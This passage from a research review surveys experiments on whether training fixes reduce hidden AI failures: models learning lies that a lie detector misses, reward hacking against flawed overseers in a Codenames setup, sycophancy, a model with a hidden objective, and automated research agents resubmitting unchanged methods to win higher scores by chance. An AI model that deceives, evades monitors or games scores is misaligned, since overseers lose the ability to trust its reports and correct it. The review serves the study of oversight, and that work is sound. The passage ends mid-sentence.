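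The reply is only partly convincing. Wen and colleagues presented their setup as a standard training pipeline and did not mention the missing story. Their human raters could see the passage for three minutes, so the reward model had much less information than the people it stood in for. The critics add that the earlier studies that withheld the text from judges gave them other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations. Still, some evaluators do lack access to the underlying material, such as an AI judge that reads only a coding agent's final report.

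Chandna and colleagues did not challenge the raters' verdicts, which show that training can make real people detect fewer errors even when they work just as hard as before. But we can no longer use the result to estimate how often ordinary training has this effect or how large it usually is, and the critics think the published figures are probably much too high. The criticism weakens the APPS result less, because its reward came from running the programs. The training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

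Nobody repeated the human study in the repaired setting, so the missed-error rate there is unknown. The rise in accuracy makes an increase in hidden failures less likely. The critics report that accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, so wrong answers fell from 51% to 28% of the total. If raters would have missed 46.7% of errors at the start, as in the original study, hidden failures would have begun at about 24% of answers. They could then have increased only if raters approved more than 85% of the remaining wrong answers. That would be a very large drop in detection, but only a new study with human raters could rule it out.

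The critics agree that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in products that optimised for user feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some separate experimental support. Training on ratings raised the share of responses with a perfect score to more than 80%, and in a marketplace scenario the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true). These results count misleading language, not wrong answers that evaluators approved, so they can't be converted into a missed-error rate.

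### Training with a lie detector

Unlike Wen and colleagues, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied training meant to make a model more honest. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, they gave simulated labellers a lie detector and tested whether the resulting model would stop lying or learn to tell lies that the detector missed.

They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, and two possible replies. In one example, an app has accidentally recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. A reply counts as deceptive only if the background information directly contradicts it, so the correct label is hard to dispute.

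The detector was a simple statistical classifier. It read the model's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, and estimated whether a reply was a lie. The researchers trained it on 5% of the data, using the true labels. It then helped to label the rest as follows:

1. If the detector flagged a deceptive reply, a careful labeller reviewed it and recognised the lie. The reply was worth −1.
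2. If the detector missed a deceptive reply, a less careful labeller saw it and liked it. The reply was worth +2.
3. A truthful reply was worth 1.

Simulated labellers chose between the two replies using the Bradley–Terry formula from the first section. They preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. By the formula, they would prefer a detected lie about 12% of the time, although the paper states 5%.

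These rewards do not make honesty the best policy. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns on average

−1 × t + 2 × (1 − t) = 2 − 3t.

When t is above one third, this is less than the 1 it would earn for telling the truth. But a model that can find lies the detector misses earns 2 each time it tells one, however rare those lies are. What the model learns therefore depends on whether it finds them during training.

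Detector accuracy made the largest visible difference. When the researchers trained with GRPO, an algorithm in which the model generates several replies to each question and learns from their scores, the rate of lying changed abruptly at a detection rate of about 70–75%. Below that level, the models lied in more than 85% of replies. In one pair of runs, the model lied 8% of the time after training with a detector that caught 95% of lies, and 93% of the time after training with one that caught 57%. By the calculation above, indiscriminate lying would have scored only about 0.3 in the second case, so the model must have learned to favour lies that the detector missed.

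Whether the model explored during training also mattered. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from a fixed collection of reply pairs, so the model does not try out replies of its own. Models trained this way lied in fewer than 25% of replies at realistic detection rates, and their lying increased gradually as the detector got worse. Cundy and Gleave think that a model that sees only one fixed pair for each question gets too little information to work out what escapes the detector. However, the original chat model, before any of this training, already gave deceptive replies 22% of the time, often because the background information told it to lie or because the lie was trivial. DPO therefore avoided the severe failure seen with GRPO but may not always have improved on the original model.

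The third factor was regularisation, a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero under GRPO. With a weaker penalty, the models mostly told undetected lies. The penalty made much less difference with a detector that caught about 90%. The penalty helped because the starting model was already fairly honest, so it would presumably preserve dishonesty in a model that started out dishonest.

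In the GRPO runs, a developer could also have learned little from the detector used in training. The deceptive models evaded it almost completely, so it would have flagged very few lies from the model that lied 93% of the time. In this report's terms, F was very large and d was close to zero. The detector's raw scores were more informative than its yes-or-no verdicts. Many of the undetected lies scored below the threshold but well above truthful replies, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend adding a monitor that isn't used for labelling, to check whether the model has adapted to the one that is.

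False alarms can also cause problems. In a cheaper variant, the researchers skipped the careful labeller and treated every flagged reply as a lie. Deception fell as the detection rate rose to between 80% and 90%, but increased again at higher rates, where the detector also flagged many truthful replies. The results are preliminary, and a single run accounts for some of the increase in deception, but they suggest that developers should report how often an evaluator rejects honest answers as well as how often it misses dishonest ones.

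Every labeller in the study was a formula with fixed preferences. The training and test examples came from the same dataset, which probably made detection easier than it would be in a product. GPT-4o judged whether the final replies were deceptive and agreed with human labels 91% of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish a model that lies in 8% of replies from one that lies in 93%, but not to draw strong conclusions from a difference between 8% and 15%.

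Detectors may also do worse on dishonesty that nobody planned. Wen and colleagues tried a similar method on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. The method scored 99.3% at separating good programs from bad, on a scale where 50% is chance. It did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own model, which had become misleading through ordinary rewards.

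### Describing the evaluator to the model

Another kind of fix is to keep the flawed reward but tell the model about the flaw. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) added a label describing the evaluator to each training prompt. They hoped the model would learn how its behaviour should vary with the label, and would then behave well when the label described a stricter evaluator than any in training.

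Their test of sycophancy used one-digit sums. A user proposed an answer, which was wrong half the time, and the model replied that it was correct or incorrect. Each prompt had a label giving its suggestibility level, s, as a percentage. The model earned a reward of s for agreeing with a wrong answer and 1 for correcting it. It earned the larger of 1 and s for confirming a right answer, and nothing for rejecting one. During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, labeled as 33% to 100%. At test time the label was 0%, which had never appeared in training.

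Training had almost no effect without useful labels. The model wrongly agreed with the user on 47.4% of all items before training, 47.9% after training with no label, and 47.6% after training with randomly shuffled labels. Training with correct labels reduced this to 21.6% and raised accuracy from about 50% to 73.8%. Harris and colleagues call the rate of wrong agreement a false-positive rate, but their accuracy figures imply that it is a share of all items. Since only half the proposed answers were wrong, the untrained model must have agreed with about 95% of those, and the model trained with correct labels with about 43%.

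The average covers nine training runs that differed only in their random seed. In six runs the model learned to follow the label, and in the other three it remained sycophantic. If those three stayed near 47%, the other six must have averaged about 9%. A developer who tried the method once would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of seeing it fail, and one who reported only the best run would have made the method look much more reliable than it is.

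The strict label was also not fully held out in this report's sense. Every 50 training steps, the researchers tested the model at a suggestibility of 0.25, which corresponds to a label of 17%, and used the results to choose which version to keep. That level was absent from the training examples but close to the one used in the final test. The sums were not new either, because there are only 81 ordered pairs of one-digit numbers. The test shows that the label could change how the model handled familiar sums.

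Errors that evaluators cannot see are a harder problem, and this experiment did not reproduce them, because its reward always depended on whether the user's sum was right. For half of the training range, where s was below 1, correcting a wrong sum received a higher reward than agreeing with it. At the average value of s, the two rewards were equal, which may be why training without labels changed so little. To imitate hidden failures, an experiment would need a class of errors for which no training example, under any label, gave a higher reward for the truth. The model would have to work out from the description alone that a better evaluator would object.

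Harris and colleagues also tried the method on political even-handedness, using a training set of only slanted answers. Labels raised the share of even-handed responses from 49.8% to 64.8%. The original model, which had not trained on the slanted data, scored 82.0%, although it refused to answer more often. A developer who compared the result only with the biased model would have missed that the labels repaired just part of the damage from the slanted training.

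### Flaws chosen in advance

It is often hard to tell why a reward model or a person misjudges an answer. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* avoids this problem by programming the evaluator's flaws. It uses a simplified version of the party game Codenames. A language model sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A second program then guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops when it guesses a bad one. The true score is the number of good words it has guessed by then.

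The evaluator, which the researchers call an overseer, estimates this score and gives it to the model as a reward. A lazy overseer ignores two of the good words, so its estimates tend to be too low. A negligent overseer ignores two of the bad words and overlooks some of the ways a clue can go wrong. A biased overseer considers every word but underestimates how similar two of the bad words are to the clue.

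In some runs, the researchers stress-tested supervision methods by adding an adversarial incentive, an extra reward for clues that did well with the flawed overseer and badly with a flawless one. If a method holds up when the model is directly rewarded for exploiting it, its success in ordinary runs is less likely to have been luck.

| Overseer | True score | Overseer's estimate | True score, adversarial | Overseer's estimate, adversarial |
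|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Lazy | 3.06 | 2.40 | 2.71 | 2.30 |
| Negligent | 2.78 | 4.22 | 1.73 | 4.00 |
| Biased | 2.69 | 4.26 | 1.46 | 3.94 |

Even without the adversarial incentive, the model trained by the negligent overseer had a lower true score than the one trained by the flawless overseer, yet its estimated score was far higher than either model's true score. During training, the true score tended to level off while the estimate kept rising. The adversarial incentive reduced the true score by more than a third but the estimate by only about 5%, so the overseer would hardly have noticed.

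The lazy overseer erred in the other direction by undervaluing good clues. This made the model perform somewhat worse, but it did not give anyone false confidence. An evaluator's overall accuracy isn't enough to tell these cases apart. The lazy overseer gave the exact score for 49% of clues and the negligent one for 43%, although only the negligent one seriously overrated the model.

The researchers also tested two ways of helping the overseer. In the first, the model listed the good words its clue was aimed at, and the overseer checked only those, which made up for laziness. In the second, another model also critiqued the clue by naming a bad word that the guesser would pick too early, so the overseer only had to judge the critique, which made up for negligence. With critiques, the model trained by the negligent overseer had a true score of 2.95, and still scored 2.87 under the adversarial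 incentive.

Critiques did not correct the biased overseer, because it misjudged the criticisms too. The true score was 2.60 with critiques and 2.69 without them. Critiques did limit the damage from the adversarial incentive, where the score was 2.40 with them and 1.46 without.

The researchers point out that each kind of help matches a particular flaw because of how they wrote the program, so the match is not a finding about human evaluators. It still helps with choosing a fix. A rater who approves an overclaimed report because the unfinished step is buried in a long log is like the negligent overseer, and an assistant that points to the step may be enough. A rater who approves flattery because it is pleasant to read is closer to the biased overseer, and may keep approving it after someone points it out. A fix that reduces overclaiming by helping raters find errors could therefore leave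 sycophancy almost unchanged.

### From small models to commercial fixes

One counterexample can disprove a general claim, even if it comes from a small experiment on a small model. The QuALITY and APPS results show that a rise in human approval does not guarantee fewer hidden failures. Cundy and Gleave's honest models show that training with a detector does not always teach a model to evade it.

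Exact thresholds are much less likely to carry over. Cundy and Gleave expect the detection rate at which models turn deceptive to vary with the dataset, and they found it also varied with the reward model. When they used a reward model that learned the labelling pattern more efficiently, training needed a more accurate detector to produce an honest model. A company would be wrong to treat the paper's 75% as a safe level for its own detector.

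The results could be better or worse with larger models. Cundy and Gleave tested models with one, three and eight billion parameters and found no clear trend in deception. Their detectors got slightly better at telling lies from truth as the models grew, including in a detector-only test on a 70-billion-parameter model. But they expect larger models to need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected. They also note that developers training modern reasoning models use increasingly weak penalties for moving away from the starting model. These models usually learn from their own attempts as well, so a commercial fix may resemble the GRPO runs that went wrong more than the safer DPO runs.

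The size gap between a model and its evaluator may matter more than the size of either. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) reports that AI judges did worse than random guessing when evaluating deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. It also tested peer prediction, which scores answers by how well they help predict other models' answers and needs no known correct answer. This method resisted deception better as the gap widened, including when one model was more than 100 times the size of the other. A weak evaluator's limits therefore depend partly on its task, and results from one kind of evaluator may not hold for another.

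Artificial evaluators are also too consistent. A programmed overseer has the same blind spot on every item, which makes it easier for a model to learn to exploit. Human raters get tired, disagree with each other and may become suspicious of a style that has fooled them before, which could make their weaknesses harder to learn. But people may also share biases that nobody thought to program. Wen and colleagues used a reward model or a pair of simple tests for training, but they did test the final outputs on real people.

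A developer can still use the method even if the published numbers don't apply to its own model. It could test its fix on a smaller version of that model, using tasks with known answers, and vary how much the training evaluators can see. Cundy and Gleave did this by changing only the detector's threshold. If hidden failures stay low even with weak evaluators, the fix probably does not depend on catching each kind of failure in training. If they rise sharply as the evaluators get worse, the developer needs to know whether its real evaluators are above or below the level where that rise occurs. It would need several runs at each level, because three of the nine seeds failed in the experiment with sums.

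A program can check a sum or a Codenames clue and run tests on code, but it can't verify the answers to much of what people ask a commercial model. For a legal opinion or a summary of medical research, the developer has to get the gold labels from experts.

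## Expert-labelled test sets kept out of training

An expert-labelled test set pairs questions or model outputs with verdicts from people who can judge them better than the training evaluators could. If a developer doesn't use the set to train the model or to choose between versions of a fix, they can use it to test whether the fix also reduced the failures that evaluators approved.

### Building the set

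The most useful outputs to label are those that the training evaluators approved, since that is where the hidden failures are. Suppose evaluators approve a share p of all outputs, and experts who check a random sample of the approved ones find that a share e are wrong. Then:

hidden failures = F × (1 − d) = p × e

In the first section's example, raters approved 880 of 1,000 answers before the fix, 940 under fix A and 980 under fix B. Experts who checked 200 approved answers from each version would expect to find about 18 errors before the fix, 9 under A and 18 under B, although B looked best by the raters' approval rate. Samples of 200 would barely distinguish A from the starting model, so a real study would need larger ones. Experts should also grade some rejected outputs, because otherwise the developer can't calculate F and d separately or learn how often evaluators reject honest answers.

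Experts need more time and better tools than the raters had. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets of long answers with expert verdicts. Four cover medicine, mathematics, science and programming, and the fifth, CELS, covers law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar. The clinicians who reviewed the medical answers spent a median of 29 minutes on each question and could search the web, while raters in the QuALITY experiment had three minutes per answer. Programmers who judged a program correct had to supply four test cases it passed, and those who judged it wrong had to supply one it failed.

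Experts should not know which version of a model wrote an answer, or how good that version is supposed to be. Partway through the medical work, Recchia and colleagues began telling clinicians that the model did poorly on these questions. The one clinician who reviewed every question agreed with the model 69.1% of the time before the warning and 57.6% after. Agreement barely changed among the clinicians who shared the second review (53.7% before and 54.1% after), and the questions were not randomly assigned, so the warning may not have been the cause.

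Reviewers should explain why an answer is wrong as well as marking it wrong, because they can reject a bad answer for a reason unrelated to its real flaw. The CELS reviewers judged every sentence and explained what was wrong with the ones they flagged. In the science dataset, experts recorded the first step that went wrong. For an honesty fix, experts should also record the kind of failure, such as agreeing with a false claim, inventing evidence or not mentioning a gap in the work, so that the developer can see which kinds became rarer.

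At least two experts should judge each output independently. In the surgery part of CELS, two doctors reviewed 2,383 sentences. Both found a problem in 598, neither in 1,306, and only one in 479, so they agreed on 80%. If they flagged problems equally often, kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was about 0.56.

Recchia and colleagues labelled the 479 disputed sentences "ambiguous" and left them out when they scored models. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it can bias an estimate of hidden failures, because subtle errors are the kind that one expert catches and another misses. Of the remaining sentences, 31% were flawed. Counting all the disputed sentences as sound would lower that figure to 25%, and counting them all as flawed would raise it to 45%. A developer should either report such a range or have another expert settle the disputes. The researchers did the latter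 for programs. A university lecturer in computer science made the final decision on 32 problems where the two programmers disagreed with each other or with the original label.

Each expert label applies to one output, so when a new version of a model gives new answers, experts have to grade those too, unless each question has a reference answer to compare them with. The old labelled outputs remain useful for testing evaluators. A developer can show them to its raters or AI judges and count how many known errors these evaluators approve.

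### How well models find the errors

For the 2026 version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues ran this kind of test on eight models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Opus 4. Each model had to decide whether an answer was flawed and, if so, name the error. A Claude model then judged whether the tested model's description matched the experts'. The table shows how often the best model named the right error in flawed material, and how often human experts did where the researchers tested them.

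| Material | Where the errors came from | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | A GPT-4 model's own mistakes | 80.4% | 34.4% |
| Science solutions | GPT-4 drafts, most of them revised by specialists | 69.1% | – |
| Mathematics solutions | Errors that GPT-4 inserted and the researchers checked | 87.4% | – |
| Arguments for the wrong verdict on a program | GPT-4 | 76.8% | 59.6% |
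| Arguments for the right verdict with faulty reasoning | GPT-4 | 40.1% | 26.4% |
| Sentences about law | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 81.9% | 58.7% |
| Sentences about Lojban | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| Sentences about surgery | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 81.9% | 84.6% |

On the science solutions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at separating flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at identifying the error. A judge like this may be reacting to surface signs of a bad answer, so a fix that removed those signs could lower its detection rate.

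Both models and people did worst on arguments that reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning. Overclaiming often takes this form, as when an agent reports a correct result but misdescribes the checks behind it. The experts often disagreed on how to label these items, so some of the low scores may come from unclear labels.

AI judges seem to find considerably more errors when they have a reference answer. When o3 could see the correct science solution next to the flawed one, it identified 78.5% of the errors, compared with 69.1% for the best model without the correct solution. Developers who use an AI judge on a held-out set can give it the experts' answers, which evaluators in training usually lack.

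These models are now well behind the best available, and Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the errors are partly artificial. A model that has learned from ratings may make errors that are harder to find. The table therefore can't show how often a current evaluator catches errors in a current model's answers, although a developer could run its own evaluators on the same material.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

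Some questions need knowledge from several fields, and no single expert can answer them. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, suggest asking specialists to rule out answers in their own fields. A cardiologist may not know what disease a patient has but may be able to say that it is not a heart condition. They show how to estimate a model's accuracy from such labels without knowing any of the right answers.

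The method is easiest to follow for questions with K options. Suppose a specialist rules out one wrong option per question, and each wrong option is equally likely to be the one. A model that gives the right answer always avoids the ruled-out option. A model that gives a wrong answer still avoids it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). If A is the model's true accuracy, the share of questions on which it avoids the ruled-out option is

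q = A + (1 − A) × (K − 2)/(K − 1),

and rearranging gives

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time is right only 70% of the time. Labels that only rule out an option are easier to collect than ordinary labels, but in this example a developer would need nearly four times as many of them to estimate accuracy equally precisely. Yin and colleagues also give ways to combine a few ordinary labels with many of the weaker kind.

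The method assumes that specialists rule out all wrong options equally often, which is a problem when testing for hidden failures. Specialists will probably rule out absurd options more readily than plausible ones, and a good model's mistakes tend to be plausible. Suppose the model in the example is right 70% of the time, but specialists rule out its wrong answers half as often as the formula assumes. The model would avoid the ruled-out option 95% of the time, and the formula would put its accuracy at 85%. The estimate would leave out half of the model's errors, mostly the convincing ones. The method also needs a fixed list of options, so it suits diagnoses better than an agent's report on its own work.

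### Items, domains and kinds of failure

A developer can hold out items, domains or kinds of failure from training. Held-out items are new questions of a familiar sort, which show whether the model has only memorised its training examples. Held-out domains are new subjects, as when a developer trains a fix on medical questions and tests it on legal ones. Held-out kinds of failure are forms of dishonesty that the training didn't cover. For instance, a developer could train a model to stop agreeing with false factual claims, then test whether it also stops overpraising essays and reporting unfinished work as done.

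Holding out kinds of failure is useful because it imitates a problem that nobody thought to train against. But evaluators may still be able to spot a held-out failure. A new legal question may produce an error that any rater would notice, while raters may have always approved certain errors in answers to a familiar type of question. Whatever a developer holds out, it still has to examine outputs that its evaluators passed.

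Anthropic researchers used this design in 2025, when they built a model with a hidden objective. They taught it false beliefs about 52 biases in reward models, trained it to exploit some of those biases, and tested it on others. A model that also exploits biases that training never rewarded has learned something more general than the specific behaviours it was trained on. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that auditing teams then tried to uncover the 52 biases, and some failed even after tens of hours of work. When failures are this hard to find, a test set that covers only known kinds of failure will probably miss some.

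The same design can test a fix by training against some kinds of dishonesty and measuring the rest. But the 52 biases were deliberately related, since the model believed reward models would favour each of them. Flattery and overclaiming may have less in common, so a fix for flattery that leaves overclaiming unchanged may still work well on flattery, including the flattery that raters miss.

### When the labels are wrong

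Expert verdicts contain errors too. Recchia and colleagues took their medical questions from MedQA, a set of exam-style questions with an answer key. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither clinician chose the answer in the key. The questions may have been too hard, the key may have been wrong, or standards of practice may have differed, since the questions were American and most of the clinicians worked in Britain. The researchers excluded all 97 from their main results. They also set aside seven of the 198 questions in the high-quality subset of GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, because their experts disagreed with the question writers.

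Even a few wrong labels matter when failures are rare. Suppose 3.5% of verdicts are wrong, about the same share as those seven questions, and failures and passes are equally likely to be mislabelled. A fix that cut the true failure rate from 4% to 1% would appear to cut it from 7.2% to 4.4%. A developer who knows how often the labels are wrong can correct for this.

Errors that experts and raters both miss are harder to correct for. The share e in the formula above counts only the errors experts find, so it will also fall if a fix makes errors subtle enough to fool them. Giving experts extra time and sources makes them less likely to be fooled but can't rule it out.

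The problem gets worse as models overtake the people who grade them. On the medical answers, the best model named the right error more than twice as often as a clinician did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to clinicians, who worked alone on questions chosen to be difficult, and a panel might have done better. But it shows why a developer can't assume that the expert is right whenever a model and an expert disagree. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, an expert is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In every 100 questions, only the model would be right on about 18 and only the expert on about 8, so most of the model "errors" the expert recorded would be the expert's own mistakes.

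The expert can still add information, particularly if they have sources that the model lacked or can run a program. A developer can also ask the expert to find a specific error in the model's reasons, then have someone else check the reported error. The expert should give a verdict before reading those reasons, because reading them may persuade the expert of a wrong answer.

### Choosing between versions with the same set

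A held-out set loses its value if a developer repeatedly uses it to choose between versions of a fix. Suppose a developer scores 150 versions on the same 200 questions, and every version has a true failure rate of 20% on such questions. If their errors are independent, the best version will appear to fail on only about 13%, but it would fail on about 20% of a fresh set. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions, which usually reduces this distortion but does not eliminate it.

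None of the 200 questions in this example entered the training data, but the developer still used them to choose which model to keep. Repeated selection also favours versions that score well because labels are wrong or graders miss certain errors. Developers therefore need one test set for choosing between versions and another that they use only once, after making the choice.

AI agents make this more pressing because they can try so many versions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to fix ten problems in small open models, including sycophancy, deception and concealed uncertainty. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, receiving scores and reading each other's results. The best method for a problem had typically scored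 highest of about 150, on benchmarks that averaged about 200 test examples each.

A monitoring system flagged cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. One of these reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none became a reported result.

### What the automated researchers could not see

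Chen and colleagues used three layers of evaluation:

| Evaluation | What the agents had | How the researchers used it | What did the grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three to five benchmarks per problem | Names and scores, but no test examples | To rank the agents' methods | Fixed rules or AI judges |
| One more benchmark per problem | Neither its name nor its examples | To choose among the leading methods | Fixed rules or AI judges |
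| Petri, a tool that simulates conversations | No feedback from it during the main search | To test the chosen method | Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also ran the conversations |

For all ten problems, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmark. The researchers used that benchmark to choose which method to study further, which they acknowledge made it a validation set and left Petri as the test. The chosen methods also beat the untrained models on Petri in almost every comparison, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

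In side experiments, the separate evaluations showed that some gains mostly didn't carry over beyond the benchmarks being optimised. When agents working on prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads) could optimise only one benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score there. On two other benchmarks for the same problem, it closed the gap by 2.0% on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. In another run, the researchers accepted only unusual ideas for reducing sycophancy. The winning method beat the ordinary one on the benchmarks the agents were optimising but did worse on Petri, where it barely improved on the untrained model.

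Rankings near the top of the leaderboard were also a poor guide to results on Petri, whose judge scored deception from 1 to 10, with higher scores being worse. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. The agents' later progress may have been specific to the benchmarks, but Chen and colleagues note that the small models may have reached their limit, or the test may have been too small to show slower gains.

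Chen and colleagues held out scenarios, domains and formats, but deliberately not kinds of failure. They required each withheld benchmark to involve the same mechanism as the ones the agents optimised. For example, they treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, and did not expect a fix for one to work on the other. This is a reasonable way to test whether a method has overfitted, but it can't show whether the model became more honest in ways that nobody targeted.

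These results were all scored automatically. Before admitting each benchmark, people inspected roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses. Even if they found no wrong labels among 25 examples, the error rate could be as high as 11% at the 95% confidence level. On Petri, an AI judge classified replies as sycophantic or deceptive, and Kasneci and Kasneci's comparison of two judges shows how much such classifications can depend on the model making them. A sycophantic reply that both the benchmark scorers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted would have counted as a success at every stage.

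The researchers first published the work in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They argued that it avoided the danger Bowkis and colleagues had described, that undetected errors would leave people falsely confident, because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked. The later version drops "reliably" from the title and replaces the quoted phrase with a reference to pre-specified benchmarks and evaluations. The new wording is more accurate because, although a fixed benchmark prevents an agent from persuading a reviewer, people or models still wrote its labels and scoring rules, and the agents' methods can exploit any mistakes in them.

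Claims about side effects need the same care. Anthropic said in its summary that the fixes did not degrade capabilities. But in the paper, scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten reported methods, and for five the drop was 9.5 to 12.0 percentage points. The methods passed because the check only caught drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best result scored 65% on a Petri audit, close to the released model's 72%. But this time Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The researchers would need experts to grade a sample of the replies that Petri's judge passed to find out whether the model had also improved on failures the judge misses.

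## Sandwiching: supervision by non-experts, grading by experts

Experts can find hidden failures by grading a finished model, but their grades don't show whether a better way of collecting ratings would have prevented those failures. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed an experiment to test this. Non-experts supervise a model on a task they can't judge reliably on their own, and experts who took no part in the supervision grade the result. Cotra called the design sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups.

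Her example was medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any one clinician has read, along with outdated studies and bad advice from social media. People with no medical training try to get it to give only good advice, without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature. They might ask the same question in many ways and accept only the answers that stay the same. Once they are satisfied, clinicians grade the model's advice and compare it with advice from a model trained under clinicians' supervision.

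The non-experts have to decide for themselves when the model is good enough. A developer whose raters miss errors is in the same position.

### The first experiment

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version of Cotra's idea, which was still untested. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems in ways that keep working when the systems are more capable than their supervisors. In their version, participants could talk to the model but not train it, and answer keys replaced expert graders.

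The participants answered four-option multiple-choice questions. Some came from MMLU, a benchmark based largely on practice exams for school, university and professional students. Others came from QuALITY, the reading benchmark that Wen and colleagues later used. Its stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes per question. The model was a chatbot with 52 billion parameters that Anthropic had trained on human feedback to be helpful. Participants could ask it anything and restart the conversation to see whether it gave the same answer again.

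Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five people for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the chatbot and then a different 100 without it. The researchers dropped one person from each group because those two beat the model, scoring 84% and 89% without help. The design needs supervisors who know less than the model, but dropping these two also made it harder to see cases where the chatbot didn't help.

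| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, combined vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Estimated expert level | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants did better with the model's help than either they or the model did alone. But their combined vote, which gives more weight to more confident participants, was still 12 points below the expert estimate on MMLU and 7.5 points below it on QuALITY. Those estimates are loose, because the MMLU estimate is a guess by the people who created the benchmark at what a committee of experts would score, and the QuALITY estimate comes from teams of readers with no time limit.

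The chatbot also raised people's average confidence, from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. These averages are close to their actual accuracy, but the most confident answers were much less reliable than they seemed. The combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions and 89 of the 100 QuALITY questions, but it was right on only 81% and 88% of these. About 16 of the 22 wrong answers on MMLU and 11 of the 14 on QuALITY had maximum confidence, so a developer who sent only the doubtful answers to an expert would have missed most of the errors.

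Participants described tactics that could help raters looking for dishonest answers. On QuALITY, they asked the chatbot for a quotation and checked it against the story. On MMLU, they asked whether each option was true or false, starting a new conversation each time. They also found the chatbot sycophantic. It readily accepted corrections, which helped when the participant was right, but it also went along with their misunderstandings.

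The experiment was easier than real supervision in one important way, because participants saw the correct answer after each question. They learned little about the subjects from this, and their accuracy improved by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the experiment. But they could see which tactics were working, and a rater supervising a model on questions without known answers doesn't get that feedback.

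### Checking or deferring

The scores alone don't show whether people caught the model's errors. In *Confirmation Bias*, a study led by Modulo Research, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) analyzed the conversations from the experiment. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They did best on questions where they sent none. The researchers suspect that people often answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted whatever the model told them.

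By a rough calculation, this strategy could explain the MMLU result. Suppose participants knew the answers to 43% of the questions and guessed on the rest. With four options per question, they would score about 57% alone, which matches their actual score. If they accepted the model's answer instead of guessing, and the model was right on 57% of those questions, they would score about 76%, close to the 75.4% they actually scored with the model.

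This doesn't prove that participants simply deferred. The model was probably worse on the questions that people also found hard, and hard questions may lead to longer conversations whatever strategy people use. The QuALITY conversations showed no link between length and accuracy, which fits this explanation because people who hadn't had time to read a story could seldom have known the answer without help.

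For an honesty fix, it matters greatly whether people check the model's answers or defer to them. People who defer can score well as long as the model is usually right, but they approve every wrong answer that they don't already know is wrong. Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend comparing any method of supervision with simply deferring to the model.

### Models in place of the non-experts

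Human participants are slow and expensive, so some researchers replace them with weaker models, an approach known as artificial sandwiching. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, making mistakes as it went. They then trained a large model on the small model's labels, and trained another copy of the large model on correct labels for comparison. They measured the result with the "performance gap recovered":

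(large model trained on weak labels − small model) / (large model trained on correct labels − small model).

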